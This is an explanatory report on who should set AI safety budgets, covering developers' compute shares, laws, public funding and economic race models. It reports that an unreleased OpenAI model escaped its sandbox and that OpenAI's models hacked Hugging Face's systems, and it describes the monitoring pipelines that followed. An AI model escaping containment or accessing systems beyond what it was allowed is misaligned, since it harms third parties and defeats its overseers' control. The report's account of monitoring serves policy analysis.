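# Who should decide how much is spent on AI safety: developers, governments or international bodies

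## What is being decided, and who decides it today

AI safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time that companies, governments and others use to find, prevent or limit harm from AI systems. The dispute over who should set the amount centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies now choose the amount themselves. Laws in the European Union and a few American states require them to assess the risks of their models and publish how they handle those risks, but do not specify how much to spend. Some people want to keep this arrangement, while others want national governments or an international body to make part of the decision.

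Lawmakers disagree about which companies count as frontier developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American bills often cover only developers that use a very large amount of computation in training, sometimes with a cost or revenue threshold as well. The European thresholds are lower, and European regulators can also designate a smaller model if they think it poses a systemic risk, so a company can be covered by the European rules but not the American ones.

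### Four decisions

The question of how much to spend on safety runs together four decisions:

1. how large the safety budget is, in money and people;
2. what share of its compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, a developer gives to safety;
3. what standard a model must meet before the developer trains it further, uses it inside the company or releases it;
4. how fast development goes.

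These come in different units, so a company's safety effort can look large in one and small in another. Safety research usually needs less compute than a large training run, a caveat Anthropic attached to its own figures, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A developer could therefore assign a third of its researchers to safety and still report that safety uses less than 10% of its compute.

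Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how changing one decision affects the others. In July an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and OpenAI found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. The company raised its standard and began to monitor its models much more widely, which added about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). With a fixed stock of chips, a developer facing that overhead completes about a sixth less of the monitored work. It can buy more chips, which increases the budget, or slow down. OpenAI slowed down, pausing frontier training and shifting resources towards safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In November OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new requirements slow the release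 of models.

The same company could have started with any other decision on the list. A pause would free chips and researchers for safety work. A fixed budget would limit how much monitoring the company could run, and therefore which standard it could meet and how soon.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a worked example of how a developer's compute could be divided differently. The imagined developer starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research, which makes models more able, and 4% on other research, which includes safety. Capabilities research is then cut to 19% and other research rises to 11%. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, by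 a year. Nearly all of that effect comes from taking compute away from capabilities. Safety research gains far less compute than capabilities research loses, so someone who cares mainly about pace and someone who cares mainly about the safety budget could disagree about whether the reallocation was enough.

### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending has five main parts. The best known is research on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model).

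Testing for dangerous abilities is separate work, often done by separate teams. Testers check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might escape human control. American legislation also focuses on these dangers. All the state bills in CSIS's comparison cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most also cover loss of control.

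Monitoring models in use is another expense. Some of it is meant to catch customers who misuse a model, and some covers the developer's own AI agents, which now do much of the research and engineering inside these companies. Infobae reported that Anthropic had more than 30,000 such agents running at once when it examined over a billion of their decisions, and that its live monitors blocked about one in 47,000. Unlike research costs, monitoring costs grow with every additional use of the model.

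Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that are produced by training and make up the finished model. Anyone who steals a copy can use the model without any of the company's controls. Security also includes containing the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut its training clusters off from the internet and had teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

The last part is research that happens outside the company or that the company gives away. It covers grants to universities, work in public institutes, published findings, and access for outside testers.

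Ordinary accounts do not list safety spending as a separate item. Epoch AI, a research group, divides AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, and safety spending is spread across all four. Anyone calculating a safety figure has to decide what to include, and two kinds of work are the hardest to classify.

Product moderation, the filtering of abusive, sexual or otherwise unwanted material, prevents harm to people. But a company would pay for much of it anyway because customers and advertisers demand it, and it does little about a model that deceives its developer. Whether it counts as safety spending depends on which harms the spending is meant to prevent. American bills concentrate on catastrophes, with thresholds such as 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Moderation fits far better with the EU's rules, which also cover large-scale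 manipulation and violations of rights.

Reliability work makes a model err less often. A model that follows instructions accurately is safer in a hospital, but it also sells better and may be more capable in every other use, including dangerous ones. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) looked for a definition that companies couldn't evade by reframing their activities. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition, and preferred to count some harmless work as capabilities research rather than let capabilities research pass as something else. That seems the right bias for a rule on pace, but under a rule that rewards safety spending, a company would get no credit for reliability work that prevented accidents.

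Counting staff runs into the same difficulty. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* commissioned a search of public profiles, which found 373 full-time safety staff at four leading developers. The search included people who protect users from psychological harm as well as people who work on alignment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none supplied its own figure. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

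### Spending floors and safety standards

A government that wants more safety can regulate how much companies put into it, through a spending floor, or the results, through a safety standard. A spending floor requires a company to devote at least a given share of its research budget or compute to safety, such as 20% of research compute. A safety standard sets what the company must do or show, without setting how much it must spend to comply. For example, a standard could bar a company from releasing a model until an outside tester has found that the model gives no serious help with a biological weapon.

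If a developer discovers a way to make its models safe at a tenth of the usual cost, it keeps the savings under a safety standard, but under a spending floor it must still spend the required amount on something. If nobody yet knows how to test for a danger, a standard can't cover it because there is no pass mark, but money spent to meet a floor can still fund research into it.

This dependence on knowledge has already shaped policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says it is why his company at first asked only for disclosure laws. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too unclear for anyone to know how best to test for them, and that early rules might have produced paperwork while missing the real risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding tests.

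A spending floor requires a workable definition of safety spending. Compute looks promising as a measure, and Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But an auditor can more easily verify how long a chip ran than what it was used for. A company under a floor has a strong incentive to settle doubtful cases in its own favour and rename existing work as safety work, a practice known as relabelling.

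Larsen and Dean propose a cap rather than a floor or a standard. It would limit the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research and let the company put the rest wherever it likes, including into sales.

### The three candidates and their tools

Developers decide how much to spend on safety through their internal budgets and through a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework affects spending indirectly, because a promise to run a test commits staff and chips to it. People well above the researchers may make the final decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group can review decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions.

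Governments can use laws, levies and public grants. A law can set a spending minimum or a standard that companies must meet with their own money. A levy is a compulsory charge on companies that pays for safety work chosen by someone else, so the company decides neither the amount nor the projects. Public grants also put both decisions outside the company, but they use taxpayers' money. The European Union makes binding law for its members, so it is grouped with governments here.

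International bodies could work through a treaty, a joint fund to which several states contribute, or a shared standard that each state enforces at home. The nearest thing so far is a set of voluntary commitments that 20 leading AI companies signed around a summit in Seoul in 2024.

All three candidates would rely on independent evaluators, outside bodies that check a developer's models or safety practices. Some laws call such a body an independent verification organization. Evaluators do not set budgets, but without them regulators and rival companies have only the developer's word for how it spends its money and how safe its models are. Evaluators depend on access to the developer. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo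 to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

### Who decides now

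In the United States, the federal government has mostly left decisions about AI safety spending to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027. These milestones concern supervision and do not include a budget.

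The binding rules come from the EU and from states such as California, New York and Illinois. CSIS found four duties that recur across the laws and schemes it compared: adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of each model, and mitigate them. The laws differ on independent evaluation. Illinois requires it, while California requires developers only to disclose whether they used it. Testing and mitigation cost money, so these laws probably increase spending, but a company could meet all four duties without funding any long-term alignment research.

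There are four positions on whether and how to change this arrangement. The first is to leave the decision with developers. Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both argued in September 2026 that AI companies would pace development safely on their own, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Supporters of a spending floor want governments to set the minimum share that companies spend on safety. Supporters of safety standards want governments to decide what standards a model must meet and leave the budget to the company. Supporters of international bodies want states to decide together, because a country that acts alone may only let another take the lead.

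Few proposals fit only one of these positions. Amodei wants to require testing by qualified third parties, which could be private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, and to let the government block models that fail. Each company would still set its own budget. In a later essay, which thezvi discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei combines a legal minimum with the hope that rivals will follow the example of responsible companies. Larsen and Dean would start with companies voluntarily disclosing their use of compute and letting an auditor check it. Regulation could later make this compulsory, and they want the year gained to be used to build a more durable regime, such as an international agreement. The White House accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether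 to give it legal force.

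## How much is spent on AI safety now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the most direct public figure. It estimates that safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July that year. OpenAI has also published percentages, but they measure other things. None of these figures is a safety budget, and estimating one from them takes a good deal of guesswork.

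### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's estimate covers only research compute and excludes the chips that serve paying customers. Infobae gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what the company counted as safety. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic called the figure conservative because it counted work that advances safety and capability equally as capability work. Splitting that work evenly would have raised the safety share by an amount that depends on how much of the research is mixed.

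A single week is a short sample, because the safety share of compute can change even when the amount of safety work doesn't. If safety work uses 6 of the 100 units of compute in use, and a training run using 30 units ends, the safety share rises from 6% to 8.6% (6 out of 70) until something else uses those chips. The share falls when a large run begins.

The figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and it also leaves out salaries, security and outside grants. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who will monitor metrics like this one. It expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow development so that safety work can keep up.

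Anthropic gave a second figure, 12%, and news reports disagree about what it measures. A Reuters report in The Business Times said the safety share rose to 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* interpreted it the same way, and Ghaffary in Bloomberg gave a range of 6 to 12% depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12% to be AI-driven research's share of all research compute, in which case the figure does not measure safety work.

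The majority reading is probably right. Reuters, Bloomberg and Infobae all reported it within about a day of the release, while EconoTimes published five weeks later. But a count of news reports is weak evidence, and the EconoTimes reading is not absurd. Anthropic had discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and anyone designing such a limit would want to know how much the agents use now. If the majority is right, AI-driven research used at most half of Anthropic's research compute that week, since otherwise the safety part of that research alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. The 6% figure is the same on either reading, so it is the safer one to use.

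The same safety work makes up a larger share of a developer's research compute than of its total compute. In Larsen and Dean's proposal, a hypothetical developer uses 4% of its total compute for research that does not advance capabilities. That is 5.9% of its research compute, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. The developer uses another 4% of the total for classifiers that look for misuse by customers. It could report a safety share of 4%, 6% or 8%, depending on the denominator and whether it counts the classifiers.

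### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its finances in a prospectus, so Anthropic's October 2026 filing was a chance to learn how much it spends on safety. A recap of the company's finances by thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, covers revenue, cash, headcount and computing but gives no figure for safety.

According to thezvi, the filing shows that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. A Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $7.3 billion in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026.

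These numbers allow a rough conversion of the 6% into dollars. If Anthropic spends at least $14.6 billion a year on computing and half of that goes to research, 6% of the research spending is about $440 million a year. If research takes a quarter of the compute, the figure is about $220 million, and if it takes three quarters, about $660 million. The split between research and customers is a guess, and so is the assumption that one week in July was typical. The true amount could well lie outside this range, and these estimates exclude staff costs.

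Staff costs are harder to estimate. Epoch AI could separate staffing from other costs for two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, but not for Anthropic. Without a staffing figure, outsiders cannot work out how much of the payroll goes to safety.

The filing shows that Anthropic is not short of money for safety. It has also committed to about $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, by the Journal's count, and most of those contracts cannot be cancelled. thezvi puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. With so much compute already on order, the decision about safety is largely about how to divide it. thezvi complains that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is one reader's judgement of its tone, and a company seeking investors has an obvious reason to sound like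 a normal business.

### OpenAI's 5 to 10% and its 20%

Mark Chen of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had moved 5 to 10% of its compute from training to safety. This figure does not show how much compute safety had before the move. Safety's share could have risen from 1% to 8%, for example, or from 15% to 22%.

OpenAI's other figure is for the monitoring that it expanded after the Hugging Face incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that this monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% "of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between workloads. Most news coverage described the figure more broadly. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. Much of it happens during training, because in reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts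 at a task and is rewarded for the good ones.

The monitoring is expensive because it works in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

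In August, OpenAI required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, a stronger model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the rule to all inference with tools. OpenAI reported that by November it was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external deployments. Monitoring may add the same percentage of overhead as it did in August, but it now covers far more compute. According to Constantin, OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for the cost.

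This 20% is unrelated to the 20% of compute that OpenAI pledged to safety research in 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled that pledge.

Some of OpenAI's costs are not included in either percentage. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that the compute used to investigate the Hugging Face hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also had engineers isolate its research systems, paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The delay may have cost more than everything else combined, depending on what the training would have been worth. OpenAI has said that it incurred "great cost" but has given no figure.

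A pause also does not automatically increase safety spending. OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments after 7 August. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise in the allocation to other models made up for about 85% of that fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These numbers imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips in the analysis and that total use fell by only about 2%. Some of the chips may have gone to safety work, since OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, but how many is unclear because the data is broken down by class of model, not by purpose.

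### Why the three percentages cannot be compared

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, OpenAI's 5 to 10% is compute moved from one use to another, and OpenAI's 20% is the overhead that monitoring adds to the work being monitored. These figures therefore don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research and 40 for customers. If it uses 6% of its research compute for safety, that is 3.6 units. If it moves 5 to 10% of all its compute from training to safety, it adds 5 to 10 units to whatever safety already had. If it monitors 25 units of inference with a 20% overhead, the monitoring uses 5 units, so the largest percentage produces one of the smaller amounts.

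The two OpenAI figures may also overlap, so adding them together could count the same chips twice. Chen spoke about a month after the company announced its new monitoring, and the compute he said had moved to safety could include the chips that run the monitors.

The two figures also cover different activities. Anthropic's live monitors screen every action of its research agents before it is carried out, which must take some compute. Monitoring of this kind makes up all of OpenAI's 20%, but Infobae does not include it in its examples of the work in Anthropic's 6%. Ghaffary, however, describes the Anthropic figure as compute for "safety monitoring". If Anthropic left its monitors out, its total safety share is higher than 6%.

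Anthropic says there is no standard method, but that other developers could publish similar figures regularly. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and would look for compute that the company has hidden.

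Larsen and Dean have worked out what such a report might contain. Companies would log each workload, convert their use of different chips into a common unit, and publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. The report would also estimate its error rate and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as not advancing capabilities. This would make companies' figures much easier to compare.

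A compute audit would still measure safety research only roughly. Larsen and Dean think that a robust audit could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead it. That is accurate enough to tell whether capabilities research takes 64% of compute or 19%. But if the 6% is a share of total compute, it is larger than the 4% that their imagined developer initially gives to other research. Westover and Sheffield's definition of capabilities research has a similar limit, because it treats work that needs little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a rule about the pace of AI development, but a good deal of safety research needs little compute.

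### Counting publications instead

Published research offers a way to compare companies without their cooperation. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, attempts this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It uses the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. The author used a language model, Gemini-Flash-3, to estimate from each title the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve to estimate how each company's safety share had changed.

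Anthropic's share clearly trended downward, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. The author, who says the share should be very high, had not expected this and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023.

The author acknowledges serious limits to the count. A short post counts as much as a year's project. Adding a paper to an index is also a smaller step than putting a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does. Anthropic's trend might mean only that its product teams have begun to publish more. The author thinks that DeepMind's share comes closest to how researchers actually divide their time, and that a better study would use preprints, which would also include companies without a tidy list of publications.

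OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years come to about six a year, so reclassifying one or two could visibly change the trend. A title is weak evidence of what a paper contains, and because of rounding, a title that the model rates 51% likely to be about safety counts as a safety publication. Monitoring and security, which account for much of the new spending at OpenAI, may produce no publications. The count is some evidence of what the three companies choose to show the public, but very little evidence of what they spend. The fall in Anthropic's share is compatible with a large rise in its safety budget if the rest of the company grew faster.

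### Public and philanthropic money

Governments usually announce AI safety funding as a sum of money, which is easier to interpret than a share of compute. But these figures go out of date quickly, and they show what the programmes started with rather than what they spend today. In 2023, the British government put an initial £100 million into a taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and funds research. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 for the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does similar testing within the federal standards agency. The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models but also promotes the use of AI, so only part of its budget goes to safety.

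Philanthropic totals depend just as heavily on definitions. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, said in early 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on one round of grants for technical safety research. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". It did not say how it would divide the money between the two or how much it would spend each year. Probably only part of the sum should count as safety spending, and counting all of it would dwarf every other philanthropic figure.

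In the table, "not established" means there is no reliable, current figure comparable with the others. It does not mean the amount is zero or the organisation has no budget.

| Source of money | Figure | What the figure covers | Current annual safety total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% of AI research compute, 13–20 July 2026 | Safety research; excludes staff and work that serves safety and capability equally | Not established; compute alone perhaps $220–660 million |
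| OpenAI | 5–10% of compute moved to safety, September 2026 | A change, with no starting level | Not established |
| OpenAI | About 20% on top of monitored inference, August 2026 | Monitoring only; may overlap with the row above | Not established |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Not established | – | Not established |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million, 2023 | Initial funding for its predecessor | Not established |
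| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million, fiscal year 2024 | One year, under its earlier name | Not established |
| EU AI Office | Not established | Safety is only part of its work | Not established |
| Open Philanthropy | About $40 million, 2025 | One round of grants for technical research | Not established |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, announced October 2025 | Health and AI resilience together, over an unstated period | Not established |

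The rows should not be added up because they cover different years and activities, and some money could appear twice, for example if a foundation paid for work at an institute that also had public funding. The gap between the American row and the first row is still so wide that even large errors would be unlikely to close it. On the lowest of the three conversions, Anthropic's safety compute alone costs about 22 times what Congress allowed for the federal testing body in 2024.

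## Why a company, a country and the world would choose different amounts

If an AI system caused a disaster, most of the victims would probably have no stake in the company that built it. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing this kind of harm. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, compare it to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. They expect much of the harm from AI to fall on third parties. For instance, biased software that a court buys to assess defendants harms the defendants.

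The benefits of safety research also go largely to outsiders. If one developer publishes a better way to detect deception in models, its rivals can use it for free. That makes the research a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they paid for it. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that these spillovers and the high upfront cost of the research lead companies to do too little of it. A group of Chinese and Western scientists has called AI safety as a whole a global public good. They want independent research funds that eventually grow to a third of AI research and development, according to Gardels in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, but their statement gives no calculation for that figure.

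Ordinary product faults are less of a problem because customers can complain, sue or leave, so the developer already pays for much of the harm. Trout expects market discipline to be weakest for catastrophic accidents that harm people who never bought the product.

### A worked example

Suppose spending s billion dollars on safety cuts the chance of a disaster to 10% × e^(−s/10), and the disaster would cost $10,000 billion. With no spending, the expected loss (the chance times the cost) is $1,000 billion. The first $10 billion of spending lowers the chance from 10% to 3.7%, and the next $10 billion lowers it to 1.4%.

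An actor that bears a fraction a of the loss wants to minimise its spending plus its own expected loss:

s + 1,000a × e^(−s/10)

One more billion of spending reduces the actor's own expected loss by 100a × e^(−s/10) billion. The actor should keep spending until that saving has fallen to 1:

100a × e^(−s/10) = 1, so s = 10 ln(100a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to three deciders, with money in billions of dollars.

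| Decider | Share of the loss it bears | Spending | Remaining risk | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2% | 7 | 5% | 507 |
| Country | 25% | 32 | 0.4% | 72 |
| World | 100% | 46 | 0.1% | 56 |

When the developer stops spending, another $1 billion would reduce the world's expected loss by about $50 billion but the developer's own by only $1 billion, so stopping there is rational for the developer. Most of the possible gain comes from moving the decision from the developer to the country, which lowers the total cost by $435 billion. Moving it from the country to the world saves another $16 billion. The first move achieves this much only if the country is large, because a country that bore 1% of the loss or less would spend nothing.

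Countries can also rely on one another's spending. If four countries each bear 25% of the loss and all benefit from the same safety work, none has reason to spend more once the total reaches $32 billion, whoever paid, so without an agreement they would stop there. Reaching the world's preferred $46 billion would cost each about $3.5 billion more.

The 2% is invented, but a developer could bear only a small share of a very large loss, because it cannot pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover 1.3% of the loss in the example, although its shareholders could also lose the value of the company. A developer whose leaders care about strangers would act as though its share were higher. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case and don't think real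 companies are like that.

The other assumptions matter as much as the shares. If the initial risk is 1% instead of 10%, the developer spends nothing, the country $9 billion and the world $23 billion. If the initial risk stays at 10% but safety work is half as effective, so that the same cut in risk costs twice as much, the developer still spends nothing, but the country's spending rises to $51 billion and the world's to $78 billion. The example also assumes that more money always buys more safety. If nobody knew how to make progress on a problem, all three might reasonably spend nothing on it.

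### What competition adds

Competition can reduce safety spending even when companies would prefer to be careful. Suppose two companies each choose whether to be careful or careless, with the following earnings (company A's first):

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| A is careless | 13, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B is careful, A earns 13 by being careless and 10 by being careful. If B is careless, A earns 7 by being careless and 5 by being careful. A earns more by being careless whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both are careless and each earns 7. If both had been careful, each would have earned 10.

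If any careless company loses 4 through lost customers or legal liability, care becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A company with a careful rival now earns 10 by being careful and 9 by being careless. With a careless rival, it earns 5 by being careful and 3 by being careless. Both companies therefore choose care, and neither incurs the penalty.

The penalty has to exceed 3 to work reliably. At 2.5, a company still gains by being careless when its rival is careful, so the game can settle with one careful company and one careless one. If careless companies escape punishment half the time, the penalty has to exceed 6.

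Askell and colleagues think that customers, courts and regulators impose penalties like this in established industries, which is why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. They doubt that the same pressures would be strong enough in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and waiting for accidents to reveal the risks is a poor approach when an accident could be irreversible. Developers may also misjudge their own systems.

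They also list conditions that make cooperation more likely, including trust between companies and a larger reward when everyone is careful. In the original game trust makes no difference, because A would be careless even if it were certain B would be careful. But suppose customers' confidence in the industry raises the reward for mutual care from 10 to 14. A then does better by being careful if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. Audits and disclosure could then change A's behaviour by giving it evidence about B. Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to each other's conduct, so a one-round game probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. Some people even expect companies to raise one another's standards.

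In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants in such a race and had them repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more right away, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not detectably change how often participants chose the unsafe option. They were more likely to choose it after their rival had, and when they were falling behind.

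The findings about rivals and falling behind came from exploratory analysis, after the data did not support the planned hypotheses. The players also weren't running companies, and their choices put no bystanders at risk. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt the simple game's implication that a larger penalty will always produce more care.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus q wins. Its AI succeeds with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves every team with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams.

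Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level q by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth q times the enmity e, so the expected gain is εqe/µ. The team has a 1/n chance of winning, so the extra risk of disaster gives an expected loss of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives q = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With µ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five.

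Letting the two teams in the example know each other's capabilities raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its safety level to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about transparency. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, so each can respond if it sees the other racing. If capabilities stay hidden for a while, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Frontier developers adjust their plans continually, so this model seems the better guide to whether they should disclose their progress.

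Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms may restrain themselves without government intervention. They race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, the threat to their own profits makes them pace development. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. But the model assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so it can't show whether they would pay for enough safety research.

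*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect building the AI to do them more harm than good. Each would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's authors work, points out that firms might therefore want common rules out of self-interest.

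*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize, each counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. They put half their compute into capabilities research and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lower the risk to 6%. If arriving early no longer helped a lab win the prize, the risk would fall to 12%. If liability made each lab count all the danger it added, the risk would still be 33%, because labs could still win the prize by being fast.

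Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the labs would choose to spend half their compute on capabilities. The numbers illustrate how the race works and are not forecasts.

In this model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the risk only to 53.6%. The labs respond by raising capabilities research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers. The model probably exaggerates this response, because its labs earn nothing from serving customers. The companion model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) has a single regulated lab and counts the services that customers lose. In that model, moving compute from customers to safety, especially early on, cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without changing the pace of research. How well a larger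 safety budget works may depend on whether it sets off a faster race.

### Jones's estimate for a whole society

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tries to calculate how much a society should spend. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

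In the model, a typical American divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. Spending x lowers the risk to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the part of it that money can remove, and α is how effective the money is. This is the curve from the worked example, except that some of the risk always remains.

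The person should spend until another dollar of safety is worth no more than a dollar of consumption. At that point, the ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, the risk itself, and the value of a life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. Jones uses deliberately low values for the other two, 0.01 and 1%, and gets a ratio of 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

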